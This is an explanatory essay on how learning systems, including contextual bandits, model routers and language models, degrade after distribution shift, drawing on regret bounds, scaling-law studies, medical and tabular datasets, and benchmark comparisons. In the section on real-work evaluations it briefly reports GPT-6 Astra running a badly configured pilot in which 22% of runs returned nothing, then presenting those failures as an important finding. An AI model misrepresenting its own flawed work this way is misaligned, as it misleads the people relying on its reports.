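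### Matching the symbols to three systems

The table shows what each part of the model would stand for. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

| | Recommender | Model router | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context X | user's profile and history | embedding of the query | instructions, files and conversation so far |
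| Arms | products in the catalogue | a handful of models | every possible output |
| Reward | click or purchase | quality of the answer minus its cost | value of the finished work |
| Feedback | automatic, for products shown | automatic for some queries | often needs an expert |
| Smoothness | plausible | plausible in a good embedding | fails for raw text |
| Dimension d | modest if a few tastes explain most choices | small if queries fall into a few types | unknown |
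| Learning after deployment | usually continuous | possible | mostly between releases |

Recommenders are one of Suk and Kpotufe's examples. As in the model, a click arrives within seconds and the system learns nothing about products it didn't show. But recommenders can have many arms, and the upper bound on regret grows with K/n, the number of arms (here, products) divided by the number of rounds. With α = 1, d = 2 and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.01 for 10 products and 0.16 for 10,000, ignoring logarithms. The larger catalogue would need a billion rounds to reach 0.01. Real recommenders avoid this problem by learning from similar products as well as similar users, but the theorem doesn't use similarity between arms.

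A router has few arms, and the best one depends on the query. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down by domain the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable scores 167. A router that recognizes the two kinds of query could send mathematics to Astra and software engineering to Fable.

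Suppose software questions make up 5% of a router's first million queries and 50% of the later ones, while the mix within software questions and within other questions stays the same. The density ratio is at most 10, so γ = 0 and the old queries are as informative as about 100,000 new ones. With α = 1 and d = 2, per-round regret rises by a factor of about 2.5. The operator would get feedback on some answers but not others, since tests can grade code automatically but a user who gets a dull essay may leave without rating it. The operator could send a sample of queries to every model and grade all the answers. With two models, Perchet and Rigollet's result implies that this wouldn't improve the exponent, though it would improve the constant.

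New models are a bigger problem for a router than new queries. When one becomes available, the log contains no answers from it, so the exploration coefficient is 0 and the old queries don't help the router judge it, whatever the value of γ. An operator could treat Fable 5.2 as the same arm as Fable 5.1, but that assumes the rewards haven't changed.

For the agent, most of the mapping does not hold. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, so K/n is enormous for any realistic amount of experience. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse the best response, which violates the smoothness condition for any reasonable λ. An agent's actions also change what it sees next, which the bandit model does not allow. If the developer doesn't update the model between releases, the agent corresponds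 at best to a frozen policy, whose regret jumps after the shift and does not recover.

### A shape that can be tested

A system can do much better than its upper bound without contradicting it, so a fairer test is whether degradation follows the pattern the bound predicts. Regret should fall as a power of the amount of training data, with a smaller exponent after a larger shift. Old data should also be worth a fixed number of new examples, which produces the plateau and the recovery.

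The two exponents in the bound imply a relation that researchers can check without counting training examples. If source and target have the same d and α, then, ignoring constants,

regret after = (regret before)^s, with s = (2+α+d)/(2+α+d+γ).

On logarithmic axes, a plot of regret after the shift against regret before it should be a straight line. Its slope, s, should be below 1 because the relative jump in regret grows with experience. The same exponent converts n_P into effective past experience.

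Most studies of large models measure prediction loss, not regret. The nearest counterpart to regret is excess loss, the loss above the lowest level any amount of training could reach.

### Power laws with several possible causes

Excess loss often falls as a power of the amount of data, but a single exponent describes the decline only over a limited range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes three stages: a plateau where a model has too little data to beat its best guess, a stretch of power-law decline, and a floor.

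Estimating that exponent requires knowing the floor. Suppose the loss is 0.50, 0.35 and 0.275 after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With a floor of 0.20, the excess loss halves with each tenfold increase in examples, so the exponent is 0.30. With a floor of 0.10, the exponent seems to be about 0.20 over the first tenfold increase and 0.15 over the second. Comparing exponents before and after a shift requires two floors, and an error in either can distort the comparison.

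Even a reliable power law doesn't show that dimension is the cause. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) discuss Sharma and Kaplan's 2020 proposal that neural networks in effect perform regression on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, containing the data. They speculate that pre-training covers part of the manifold for a later task, but less densely than training on that task would. The transfer exponent measures something very close to this.

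If the dimension account is literally true, we should be able to calculate the dimension d from the exponent, because squared error for Lipschitz functions falls like n^(−2/(2+d)). *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that language statistics predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which agree with early training of language models and would imply a dimension of about 8 to 12. Later training follows a steeper curve, with an exponent near 1/3, which would imply a dimension of about 4. The Chinchilla study found 0.28, which would imply about 5. These conversions are rough because the formula is for squared error and language models usually use cross-entropy loss. Still, the implied dimension changes during training, so it can't be a property of the data alone.

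A rival account does not use dimension. Suppose the k-th most common pattern in the data has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), where a > 1 is the tail index. A sample of n examples contains roughly the n^(1/a) most common patterns, and the patterns missing from it have a total frequency of order n^(−(a−1)/a). *Effective Frontiers* (2026) predicts the same exponent, (a−1)/a. In its experiments with tail indices from 1.3 to 2.1, the measured exponents ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 and were on average within about 0.015 of the prediction.

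It is easy to add a shift to this account. Let the tail index be a_P before the shift and a_Q after it, with the patterns in the same order of frequency. The n_P old examples leave a target error of order n_P^(−(a_Q−1)/a_P), so they are worth

N = n_P^(a_Q/a_P)

new ones. With a_P = 2 and a_Q = 1.5, a million old examples are worth about 32,000. The result looks just like Suk and Kpotufe's formula, although nothing in it depends on smoothness, distance or d. One difference is that N can be larger than n_P if rare patterns were more common before the shift, whereas in Suk and Kpotufe's formula an old round is never worth more than a new one, apart from constants.

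A third account attributes the exponent to the training process. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) varies the power laws in a simplified model's data. The loss still eventually falls in proportion to training time to the power −1/3, and only the coefficient seems to depend on the data. If a shift also changed only the coefficient, it would multiply every system's loss by the same factor, however much experience the system had. Suk and Kpotufe's bound with a positive γ predicts a factor that grows with experience. Comparing losses before and after a shift can distinguish between these predictions.

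### Loss before and after a shift

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, made this kind of comparison for language models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different stages of training, and measured each one's loss on general text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two losses followed

loss on B = c·(loss on A − floor_A)^s + floor_B.

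Changing the training data shifted this curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had little effect, and model size and optimizer settings had almost none.

This partly favours the covariate-shift view, because the relation between training data and test data matters most. The floors fit that view less well. With a finite γ, enough source data would bring the target loss down to the best possible level, which is the same for every training set, but in the fitted curves floor_B depends on the training set. Either the training data don't cover part of the target distribution, or the relation being learned has changed. The second explanation is plausible for text, since the same opening words continue differently in a textbook and in a web forum.

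A model's loss can also improve without its decisions improving. In one of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' tests, Mamba's loss on a set of science questions followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. A system that picked answers with chance accuracy would show no fall in regret, even if its loss improved smoothly.

Earlier studies of image models by Taori, Miller, Fang and their co-authors, as summarized by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, found a similar pattern in accuracy. Accuracy before and after a shift is often strongly correlated, and most changes to a model keep it on the same trend line. The main exception is more diverse training data, which is roughly what a coverage theory would predict, since more diverse data can cover more of the target contexts. Some language models from an outside group also fell off the curve for their dataset, possibly because they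 use the same weights to read words and to predict them, and the formula fits poorly for some models early in training.

The evidence from heart recordings is less clear. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained more than 120 models on up to 2.3 million electrocardiograms. Some models learned to recognize six diagnoses (supervised training), while others learned from the recordings alone (self-supervised training). The researchers then froze each model, fitted a linear classifier on top for each of eleven outside datasets, and examined how the excess loss on those datasets related to the excess loss on the original data.

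The slope was below 1 in nearly every case. The table gives the average slopes and the reduction in outside loss that each implies when a model's original excess loss halves.

| Model | Average slope | Reduction in outside excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, self-supervised | 0.47 | 28% |
| ResNet, self-supervised | 0.27 | 17% |
| ResNet, supervised | 0.13 | 9% |
| Transformer, supervised | 0.13 | 8% |

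Slopes below 1 and a relative gap that grows as models improve both match the predicted shape. But the recordings alone can't determine the exponent γ. For the same outside datasets, with α = 1 and d = 2, a slope of 0.47 implies γ ≈ 6 and a slope of 0.13 implies γ ≈ 34. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a self-supervised model's original loss measures a different task. The supervised models also start near their floor, which makes their slopes hard to interpret.

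The effect of training data on outside loss is a cleaner comparison, because every model is evaluated on the same final test. The self-supervised exponent for this effect was on average 16 times the supervised one for transformers and 4 times for ResNets. Architecture also mattered. A self-supervised transformer would need 288 times as many parameters to match what a self-supervised ResNet gains from ten times as many. A minimax rate allows for such differences, since a poor method can learn more slowly than the best one. For the same reason, an operator who knew γ exactly still could not infer from it how fast a particular model improves.

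The same problem appears without any shift. On the original recordings, the data exponent was 0.13 for supervised transformers and 0.39 for supervised ResNets. Under the regression formula, the same recordings would have about 13 dimensions for the transformers and 3 for the ResNets.

Differences in training tasks may explain why Li and colleagues found that architecture matters, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it hardly does. Li's heart models were trained on three different tasks, but Mayilvahanan's language models were all trained to predict text. Networks trained on the same task may learn similar representations even if their designs differ. The heart-model results are also slightly inflated, because Li and colleagues reported each model's best result across its training steps.

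How a developer divides training among kinds of data can change the exponent. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) fits a separate curve for each of six kinds of scan. When the developers divided training in proportion to the available data, the exponents ranged from 0.17 for one type of brain MRI to 0.47 for PET scans of the head and neck. When they took account of how much each kind of scan helps the others, every exponent rose, by 8% to 55%. The bound allows for this, because changing the training mix changes the source distribution. The fitted curves have no floor, which may account for some of the variation.

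### What pre-training is worth in new data

Hernandez and colleagues measured something close to effective past experience. They trained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. The "effective data transferred", D_T, is the amount of extra Python that the second kind of model would have needed to match the first. For small amounts of fine-tuning data, they found

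D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · M^0.38,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and M is the number of parameters.

For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or about 470 times the fine-tuning data, though the paper's graph shows a factor of about 1,000. When half of the pre-training data was code in other languages, the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on D_F fell to 0.096.

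The bound assumes that the value of old data stays the same however much new data arrive. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, D_T grows slowly with D_F. A hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by 2.3 after pre-training on text and by 1.6 after pre-training that includes code. The bound's assumption is therefore a decent approximation, and a better one when the old data are closer to the new. Hernandez and colleagues propose using the exponent on D_F to measure closeness, which they treat as directional, so English may be closer to Python than Python is to English.

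The formula also produces something like a plateau. Increasing D_F from 300,000 to 3 million characters raises the total effective data by only about half. If we extrapolate, the new data overtake the transferred data at about 550 million characters, after which further gains depend mostly on new data. But the plateau reflects sample size, because the researchers trained a separate model to convergence on each amount of data rather than following a working system through a shift.

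Two results do not fit the bound. A model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much out of the same pre-training, but Suk and Kpotufe's N does not account for model size. More seriously, pre-training sometimes hurt performance, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. With plenty of Python, small models that had first learned from text performed worse than models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have sufficed. This can't happen to a count of similar past cases, because under covariate shift old data never make a well-designed estimate worse by more than a constant factor. A network that starts from old weights has no such guarantee, although Hernandez and colleagues thought better tuning might fix the problem.

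Their study also kept the amount of pre-training data fixed, so it can't test the exponent on n_P. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) varied pre-training data, fine-tuning data and model size for image tasks. Errors fell predictably as each increased, and adding pre-training data usually helped more than adding fine-tuning data or using a larger model. In the bound, pre-training data help more than new data when N is much larger than n_Q, because there is still too little new data to matter.

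*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) also defines a "transfer gap", the largest benefit that unlimited pre-training data could bring to a later task. A benefit that levels off before the task is solved is another kind of floor. The bound has no such floor when γ is finite, because N grows without limit as n_P does, though perhaps very slowly.

### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

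The gap between benchmarks and paid work is perhaps the most familiar kind of degradation after deployment. Epoch AI has tested for it on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each output against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee's work. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements.

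By November both companies had newer versions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The October versions also had similar index scores, but they had performed equally well at work.

The 17 points are uncertain, partly because the October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error over 11 tasks would be about 7.5 points. The index is also inexact, since Lee puts Fable 5.1 at 164 and Mantell and Stewart put it at 166.

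The result still shows why performance before a shift can't predict performance after it without more information. Under the bound, two systems with equal regret on the source can have very different regret on the target if their training data cover it differently. But a gap between a model's average scores on benchmarks and in deployment can have other causes, and the two averages aren't enough to tell them apart. Benchmarks may contain a different mix of tasks, which can change the average even if the model does each kind of task equally well in both settings. The reward may also have changed. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

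The size of the shortfall depends on the choice of reward. If reward is the share of requirements met, a model at 65% falls 0.35 short of an acceptable employee. If only acceptable work counts, all six models in the November test fall short by 1, because none met the full standard on any task, and the 17-point difference disappears. A partial score can also hide some failures. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

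A different set of professional tasks reverses the order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite weak results in software engineering. A model therefore has no single level of robustness. Like the transfer exponent, its robustness depends on both the training distribution and the deployment distribution. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three other sets of professional tasks and judged them too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do whole jobs.

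### Raw inputs or learned representations

The model is a reasonably good qualitative guide. In it, performance after a shift depends on how many similar cases the system has seen, and evidence from language and images also indicates that training data matter a great deal after a shift. The model also implies that a better record before a shift can accompany a larger relative deterioration after it, as slopes below 1 suggest. An operator of a router with a few models and automatic grading could even use the rule for choosing cell sizes more or less as written.

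A neural network compares learned representations of its inputs rather than the raw inputs. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces brighter images than another's, so that no image from the second hospital resembles any from the first pixel by pixel. For raw images, γ is infinite and the old data should be worthless. But if the network has learned to ignore brightness, its representations of the two sets of images may have the same distribution, in which case γ = 0. We also can't infer the dimension of its representation from the number of pixels. On this view, γ and d for raw inputs are irrelevant to any system that learns its own representation. Li and colleagues' results support this view, since one set of recordings produced very different exponents.

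The theorem can be applied to the representation Z instead of the input X only if rewards given Z stay the same after the shift. Those rewards may change if training has discarded something that affects them, as in the clinic that recorded age but not severity. A covariate shift in the inputs then becomes a reward shift for the part of the system that makes the decision.

Training a network only to recognize six heart conditions can easily make it discard too much of the other information in a recording. In Li and colleagues' study, the advantage of self-supervised training was largest for tasks unrelated to those conditions, such as predicting a patient's sex, where a self-supervised ResNet's slope was 7.6 times that of a supervised one. Broader labels can help. In a separate experiment with 927 diagnostic labels, supervised ResNets did about as well as self-supervised ones on an outside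 dataset, though supervised transformers still did worse.

A bandit that relies on a pre-trained model also inherits that model's errors. Yan, Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Learning with Incomplete Context*, study a system in which a pre-trained model fills in missing features and a linear bandit then chooses the action. With p features and T rounds, regret is at most of order

p·√T + ε·p^(3/2)·T,

apart from logarithms, where ε is the pre-trained model's error. The first term is the usual cost of learning, and its exponent doesn't depend on the dimension. The second grows in proportion to T, so per-round regret levels off at ε·p^(3/2) and further experience doesn't lower it. In Suk and Kpotufe's bound, by contrast, new data eventually repair everything.

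Yan and colleagues show that, for smooth features, ε falls like m^(−1/(2+d_S)), where m is the number of pre-training records and d_S is the number of features the system observes. This assumes that the records come from the same population as the later contexts. With p = 4, d_S = 2 and 100 million records, ε is 0.01, and per-round regret levels off at about 0.08 after roughly 2,500 rounds. If the records came from a different population, with a transfer exponent of 2, ε would in the worst case fall like m^(−1/6) instead of m^(−1/4). The shift would then raise regret by raising ε to about 0.046. Per-round regret would level off at 0.37 after only about 120 rounds, and only better pre-training could reduce it.

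## When the rewards change as well as the contexts

The covariate-shift bound no longer applies if drug A stops working, because the clinic's old records about it are then wrong.

### A discarded drug that becomes the better one

Suk and Kpotufe argue informally that their regret rate still holds when the reward changes are small enough. Let ε(x) be the largest change in any arm's expected reward at context x, and let n be the number of old contexts in the cell that the algorithm was using for x when the shift came. The changes are small enough if ε(x) is well below 1/√n at every target context.

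There are two reasons for this. After such a small change, the new best arm must have been close to the best before, so the algorithm still has it as a candidate. The old outcomes also bias the averages very little. Once m new contexts have joined the n old ones, the old ones have a weight of n/(n+m), so the bias is at most

n/(n+m) · 1/√n = √n/(n+m) ≤ 1/√(n+m).

This is no larger than the random error that the average has anyway.

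Smaller changes in reward can do harm where the algorithm has more data. In the clinic, the cell around a 27-year-old held 612 earlier patients, so changes there are harmless if they are well below 4 percentage points. The cell around an 83-year-old held 100, which raises that threshold to 10 points.

Suppose that bacteria become resistant to drug A, and its cure rate falls to a third of its old value at every age. For a 27-year-old, it drops from 0.66 to 0.22, while drug B's stays at 0.42. But the algorithm has already discarded drug B for patients of this age, and it never brings back a discarded arm. Its estimate for drug A falls slowly towards 0.22, with no current estimate for drug B to compare it with. Each of these patients loses 0.20 in expected reward, or 200 recoveries for every thousand patients. Unlike the plateau that follows a covariate shift, this loss continues however much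 new experience the algorithm gets.

The oldest patients are better protected, because the algorithm was still giving drug A to some of them and drug B to others. Suppose 50 past patients around age 83 had received each drug. If drug B's cure rate at that age fell from 0.58 to 0.20, about 90 new patients on drug B would bring its average below drug A's 0.34, and the algorithm could start giving it less often.

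A model router has the same weakness. If it has stopped sending software questions to one model, it will not detect that an update has made that model the best at them.

### What changing rewards must cost

To set a baseline, Suk and Kpotufe measure the amount of change in two ways in their 2023 paper. L is the number of rounds in which any arm's expected reward changes at any context. V is the sum of the total variation distances between each round's joint distribution of contexts and rewards and the next round's. For two arms and T rounds, no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret below a constant times

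min{ T^((1+d)/(2+d)) + V^(1/(3+d))·T^((2+d)/(3+d)), (L+1)^(1/(2+d))·T^((1+d)/(2+d)) }.

The second expression is the order of the regret for an algorithm that starts again from nothing after each of L equally spaced changes. The changes divide the T rounds into L+1 stretches. Regret in each stretch is of order (T/(L+1))^((1+d)/(2+d)), and multiplying by the number of stretches gives the expression above. Per-round regret is therefore ((L+1)/T)^(1/(2+d)), the same as for a system with data from only one stretch. The table applies this formula to a million rounds with d = 2, ignoring constants.

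| Stretches, L+1 | Rounds in each | Per-round regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

If a system's rewards change every 10,000 rounds, its worst-case regret per round therefore stays at about 0.1, however long it runs. Its total regret grows in proportion to T because L does. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the number of past changes does not matter in itself.

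We can derive the expression with V in a similar way, by restarting the algorithm every Δ rounds as the rewards drift. Learning within a block adds about Δ^(−1/(2+d)) regret per round, and the rewards move by about VΔ/T during the block. These are equal when Δ = (T/V)^((2+d)/(3+d)), where both are (V/T)^(1/(3+d)). For V = 10, a million rounds and d = 2, the best block has 10,000 rounds and the regret is again about 0.1 per round. If V grows in proportion to T, the regret per round doesn't fall with more rounds either.

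The lower bound is the smaller of the two expressions, so a large L does not force linear regret when V is known to be small. If rewards drift slightly in every round, L is close to T, but if the total drift is V = 10, the bound is only about 0.13 per round.

When Suk and Kpotufe wrote, no existing algorithm guaranteed these rates. Some general methods for handling changing rewards had regret bounds that grew like √L, while the lower bound grows like L^(1/(2+d)). For a million rounds and d = 2, the √L bound on per-round regret is about 0.3 with 100 changes. With 10,000 changes it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

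### Counting only the changes that matter

Both L and V include changes that a system doesn't need to react to. If drug A's cure rate for 27-year-olds fell from 0.66 to 0.50, it would still be the better drug. If a bad batch made it useless for two weeks when no young patients came, nobody would be worse off. Suk and Kpotufe therefore define an *experienced significant shift*, which requires a serious change in the best arm at a context the system encounters.

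The definition starts with a test for each arm. Take a cell of side r and a period in which n contexts fall in that cell. An arm is unsafe in the cell if playing it for all n of them would have added at least

√(K·n) + r·n

to the regret. The first term is the regret that any algorithm may have to accept while it learns among K arms, and the second allows for differences between contexts in the same cell. A significant shift happens when a context arrives for which every arm has been unsafe at some time since the last such shift.

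For patients aged 24 to 29, in a cell of side 1/16, drug B was already unsafe before the resistance appeared. Afterwards, drug A adds about 0.20 of regret per patient, and its total regret passes √(2n) + n/16 after about 110 patients. Neither drug has then been safe throughout, so this counts as a shift. There are never more than L+1 such shifts, and there can be far fewer.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm for this setting, CMETA, works in episodes, without being given the times of the shifts.

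1. At the start of an episode every arm is a candidate everywhere, and the algorithm eliminates arms cell by cell as evidence against them builds up.
2. At random times it starts a *replay*, a fresh run of the same elimination procedure that tries all the arms again for a limited number of rounds.
3. It checks recent intervals for arms whose estimated regret passes a threshold like the one above, with an added logarithmic factor.
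4. It keeps a master list of the arms that have passed every check since the episode began. When some cell has none left, it starts a new episode.

The replays have lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, because a large reversal shows up quickly and a small one takes longer to detect. In round t, a replay of length m starts with probability

m^(−1/(2+d)) · t^(−(1+d)/(2+d)).

A replay of length m adds regret of about m^((1+d)/(2+d)). Multiplying this by the replay's probability and summing over all lengths and rounds gives a total of order T^((1+d)/(2+d)), the same order as the regret from learning when nothing changes. Regular re-exploration therefore increases regret by only a constant factor.

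In the clinic, with d = 1 and ages evenly spread, a replay of 2,048 patients would include 128 aged 24 to 29. Drug A's regret over them would be about 25, just above the threshold, which is 24 ignoring constants and logarithms. At the 8,000th patient, a replay of this length starts with a probability of about 1 in 5,100, and longer ones would also detect the change. Until a replay detects it, young patients keep getting the wrong drug. If the bacteria had never become resistant, the same replay would have given some young patients the worse drug with no change to detect.

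With L̃ experienced significant shifts, CMETA's expected dynamic regret is with high probability at most of order

log(K)·log³(T)·(K·(L̃+1))^(1/(2+d))·T^((1+d)/(2+d)).

It also achieves the rate for V, again up to logarithmic factors and the number of arms, without knowing either quantity. If rewards change in each of a million rounds but only 99 changes are significant and experienced, the polynomial part of the bound gives regret of about 0.1 per round for two arms and d = 2.

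The logarithms seriously weaken the guarantee at realistic sizes, since log³(T) is about 2,600 for a million rounds. Even with no shifts and a constant of 1, the guarantee for d = 2 takes about 3 × 10^19 rounds to fall below the trivial value of 1. As with the constants in Algorithm 1, the result is about rates.

The restriction on contexts matters more for deployment. CMETA's guarantee requires them to be nearly uniform, meaning that every cell of side r must receive a share of contexts of order r^d. Suk and Kpotufe note that the distribution may change from round to round as long as this holds. That covers a modest change in the age mix but excludes the move to nursing homes, where nobody is under 76, and the clinic whose patients become scarcer towards age 90. Their 2020 theorem allows such shifts but requires fixed rewards. Neither result covers a deployment in which the patients change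 drastically and a drug also stops working.

A restart also affects patients of every age, even though resistance among the young may not be evidence of resistance among the old. Suk and Kpotufe point out that running a separate bandit in each small cell would work better for some localized changes. But small cells collect data too slowly to reveal short-lived shifts, and it is an open question whether one method can combine the advantages of both approaches.

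### A hidden variable with two values

Rewards can appear to change even when each action works as before, as in the clinic that recorded age but not severity. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) studies a system that observes only a proxy W for the true context Z. In the paper's simplest model, W, Z and the action are each 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from Z and 0 otherwise. W equals 1 in 80% of cases where Z = 1 and in 10% of cases where Z = 0.

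Suppose Z = 1 in 90% of rounds before the shift and in 50% afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives what the system can infer when it sees W = 0:

- before, P(Z = 1 | W = 0) = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.09) = 0.67;
- after, P(Z = 1 | W = 0) = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45) = 0.18.

Action 0 succeeds when Z = 1. When W = 0, it was the better choice before the shift, with an expected reward of 0.67 against 0.33 for action 1. After the shift, its expected reward is 0.18 and action 1's is 0.82. When W = 1, action 0 is best both before and after. A policy that keeps its old rule therefore loses 0.64 in each round with W = 0. These rounds make up 55% of the total, so the average loss is 0.35 per round.

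A policy learned from the old rounds chooses the wrong action in more than half of the new rounds, however many old rounds it learns from. The recorded contexts show only a mild shift, though. The share of rounds with W = 0 has risen from 27% to 55%, a density ratio of about 2, so the transfer exponent is 0. If this were only covariate shift, the old rounds would be about as informative as half as many new ones.

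In Deng and colleagues' simulations, agents that carried over the old estimates did worse than agents that started without any, and their regret grew linearly. To avoid this, the researchers transfer only what stays the same. For each action, the expected reward given the proxy is

sum over z of (reward given z) × P_new(Z = z | W).

The first factor comes from old data in which somebody recorded Z. The second requires the new share of Z = 1, which the system never sees but can work out from the proxy:

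P_new(Z = 1) = [P_new(W = 1) − 0.1] / (0.8 − 0.1) = (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.5.

The method needs a proxy that tracks Z closely. An error of 0.05 in the measured share of W = 1 causes an error of 0.07 in the estimate for Z. If the proxy equalled 1 in 50% and 40% of cases instead of 80% and 10%, the same measurement error would cause an error of 0.5.

With 1,000 old records, the corrected agent avoided the harm, but in the binary model it did not clearly beat an agent that learned from scratch by Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. The gains were clearer when the proxy was a set of 25 measurements of infants and their mothers, or an image of a handwritten digit. Those tests required a neural network to approximate the hidden context. In one of the two image tests, the network's estimate stayed closer to the old distribution of the hidden context than to the new one.

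A hidden variable can also affect both the recorded features and the outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a change in the hidden variable's distribution can then alter both the contexts and the link between context and outcome. In one of the paper's experiments, the outcome rises with X inside every environment but falls with X in a model fitted to the pooled data. Several methods designed to withstand shifts produced the same error.

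Algorithm 1 also pools old and new outcomes. In the experiment, adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a feature informative about the hidden variable improved predictions further. Reddy and colleagues use this to explain why, in Nastl and Hardt's earlier study of 16 tabular datasets, models that used every available feature did better after a shift than models restricted to likely causes.

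### Relearning only the part that changed

Restarting is wasteful if much of the reward function stays the same. For example, if resistance lowered drug A's cure rate by the same amount at every age, the clinic would only have to relearn the size of that drop instead of the whole curve of cure rate by age.

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, develop this idea for linear rewards. The expected reward is a weighted sum of p features of the context and action, and the weights can change over time. The weights split into a fixed part and a changing part, which has only p_res dimensions. Their algorithm, ISD-linUCB, estimates the fixed part from a long history and learns only the changing part online. With enough history, regret over T rounds is of order

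p_res·√T instead of p·√T,

apart from logarithms. If two of ten dimensions change, regret falls to a fifth, and reaching a given per-round regret takes one twenty-fifth as many rounds. A lower bound shows that the dependence on p_res is unavoidable.

The history must be much longer than the new phase, because an error in the fixed part adds regret in every new round. It must also contain enough variation in every direction, and the features that belong to the fixed part must be uncorrelated with those that belong to the changing part. The theorem treats the weights as constant during the new phase, so it describes learning after one change. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest adding a sliding window or restarts when changes continue.

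In simulations with 2,000 old rounds, 100 new ones and a known split, the algorithm's regret stayed roughly constant as the total number of dimensions rose from 3 to 10, with two of them changing. The regret of LinUCB, a standard linear bandit that used only the new rounds, kept growing. When the algorithm had to estimate the split, it still beat LinUCB with as few as 1,000 old rounds and 500 new ones, and more old rounds brought its regret closer to that of the version given the split.

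If the split wrongly treats a stable direction as changing, the system only gives up some of the benefit. Treating a changing direction as stable can do more harm, because it ties the system to a historical average that may no longer be true. This can cause a loss in every round, as when a discarded drug has become the better one. Historical data can't rule this out, because a relationship that has held so far may still break after deployment.

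### How often outcomes change in practice

Evidence from tabular data suggests that most large failures come from changes in how outcomes depend on features. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five datasets, mostly between places or periods. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations with large drops in accuracy and attributed most of the loss to changes in the outcome given the features. Changes in the features themselves were prominent only in shifts over time.

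*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method for separating losses caused by a changed link between features and outcome from losses caused by a different mix of cases. It compares a model's errors in the original and target populations on the kinds of cases that both contain. If errors on these shared cases are more frequent in the target population, the link has changed. The remaining loss comes from the different mix. Reweighting the old data may be enough to correct for a new mix, but a changed link calls for adding a missing feature or collecting new outcomes from the target population.

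Missing features seem to explain much of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved a model from California to Puerto Rico, its accuracy fell, and adding a language feature restored most of it. Reddy and colleagues also find that hidden confounding is widespread in tabular benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues also tried 60,000 combinations of methods and settings, including distributionally robust methods, which are designed for a worst-case shift. The robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones. The underlying model type and its tuning mattered more than the size of the shift a method was meant to withstand.

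These results don't show how common reward shift is among all deployments. The study selected pairs with large drops, so it over-represents causes that do large damage, and covariate shift may do little harm to a good model with plenty of data. The study also used tables, which Liu and colleagues contrast with images and text, where the input contains most of what determines the label. But the rewards of many deployed systems also depend on things outside the input that may change, such as a customer's taste or the price of a model's answers.

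Health records give an estimate that doesn't start from known failures. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used claims from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It tested for yearly changes in 242 outcomes, such as diagnoses and abnormal laboratory results, between 2015 and 2020, which gave 1,010 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then compared both on current data. Like regret, this comparison leaves out any decline that an up-to-date model would also show.

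The older model was significantly worse for the whole population in 9.7% of tasks. If each outcome had an independent 9.7% chance of shifting each year, about 40% would shift at least once in five years. In 93.0% of tasks, Ji and colleagues found some group of patients for whom the older model was worse. That higher figure should be read with caution because their algorithm searched for such groups and could use the outcome itself to define them, so a hospital could not always identify the members in advance.

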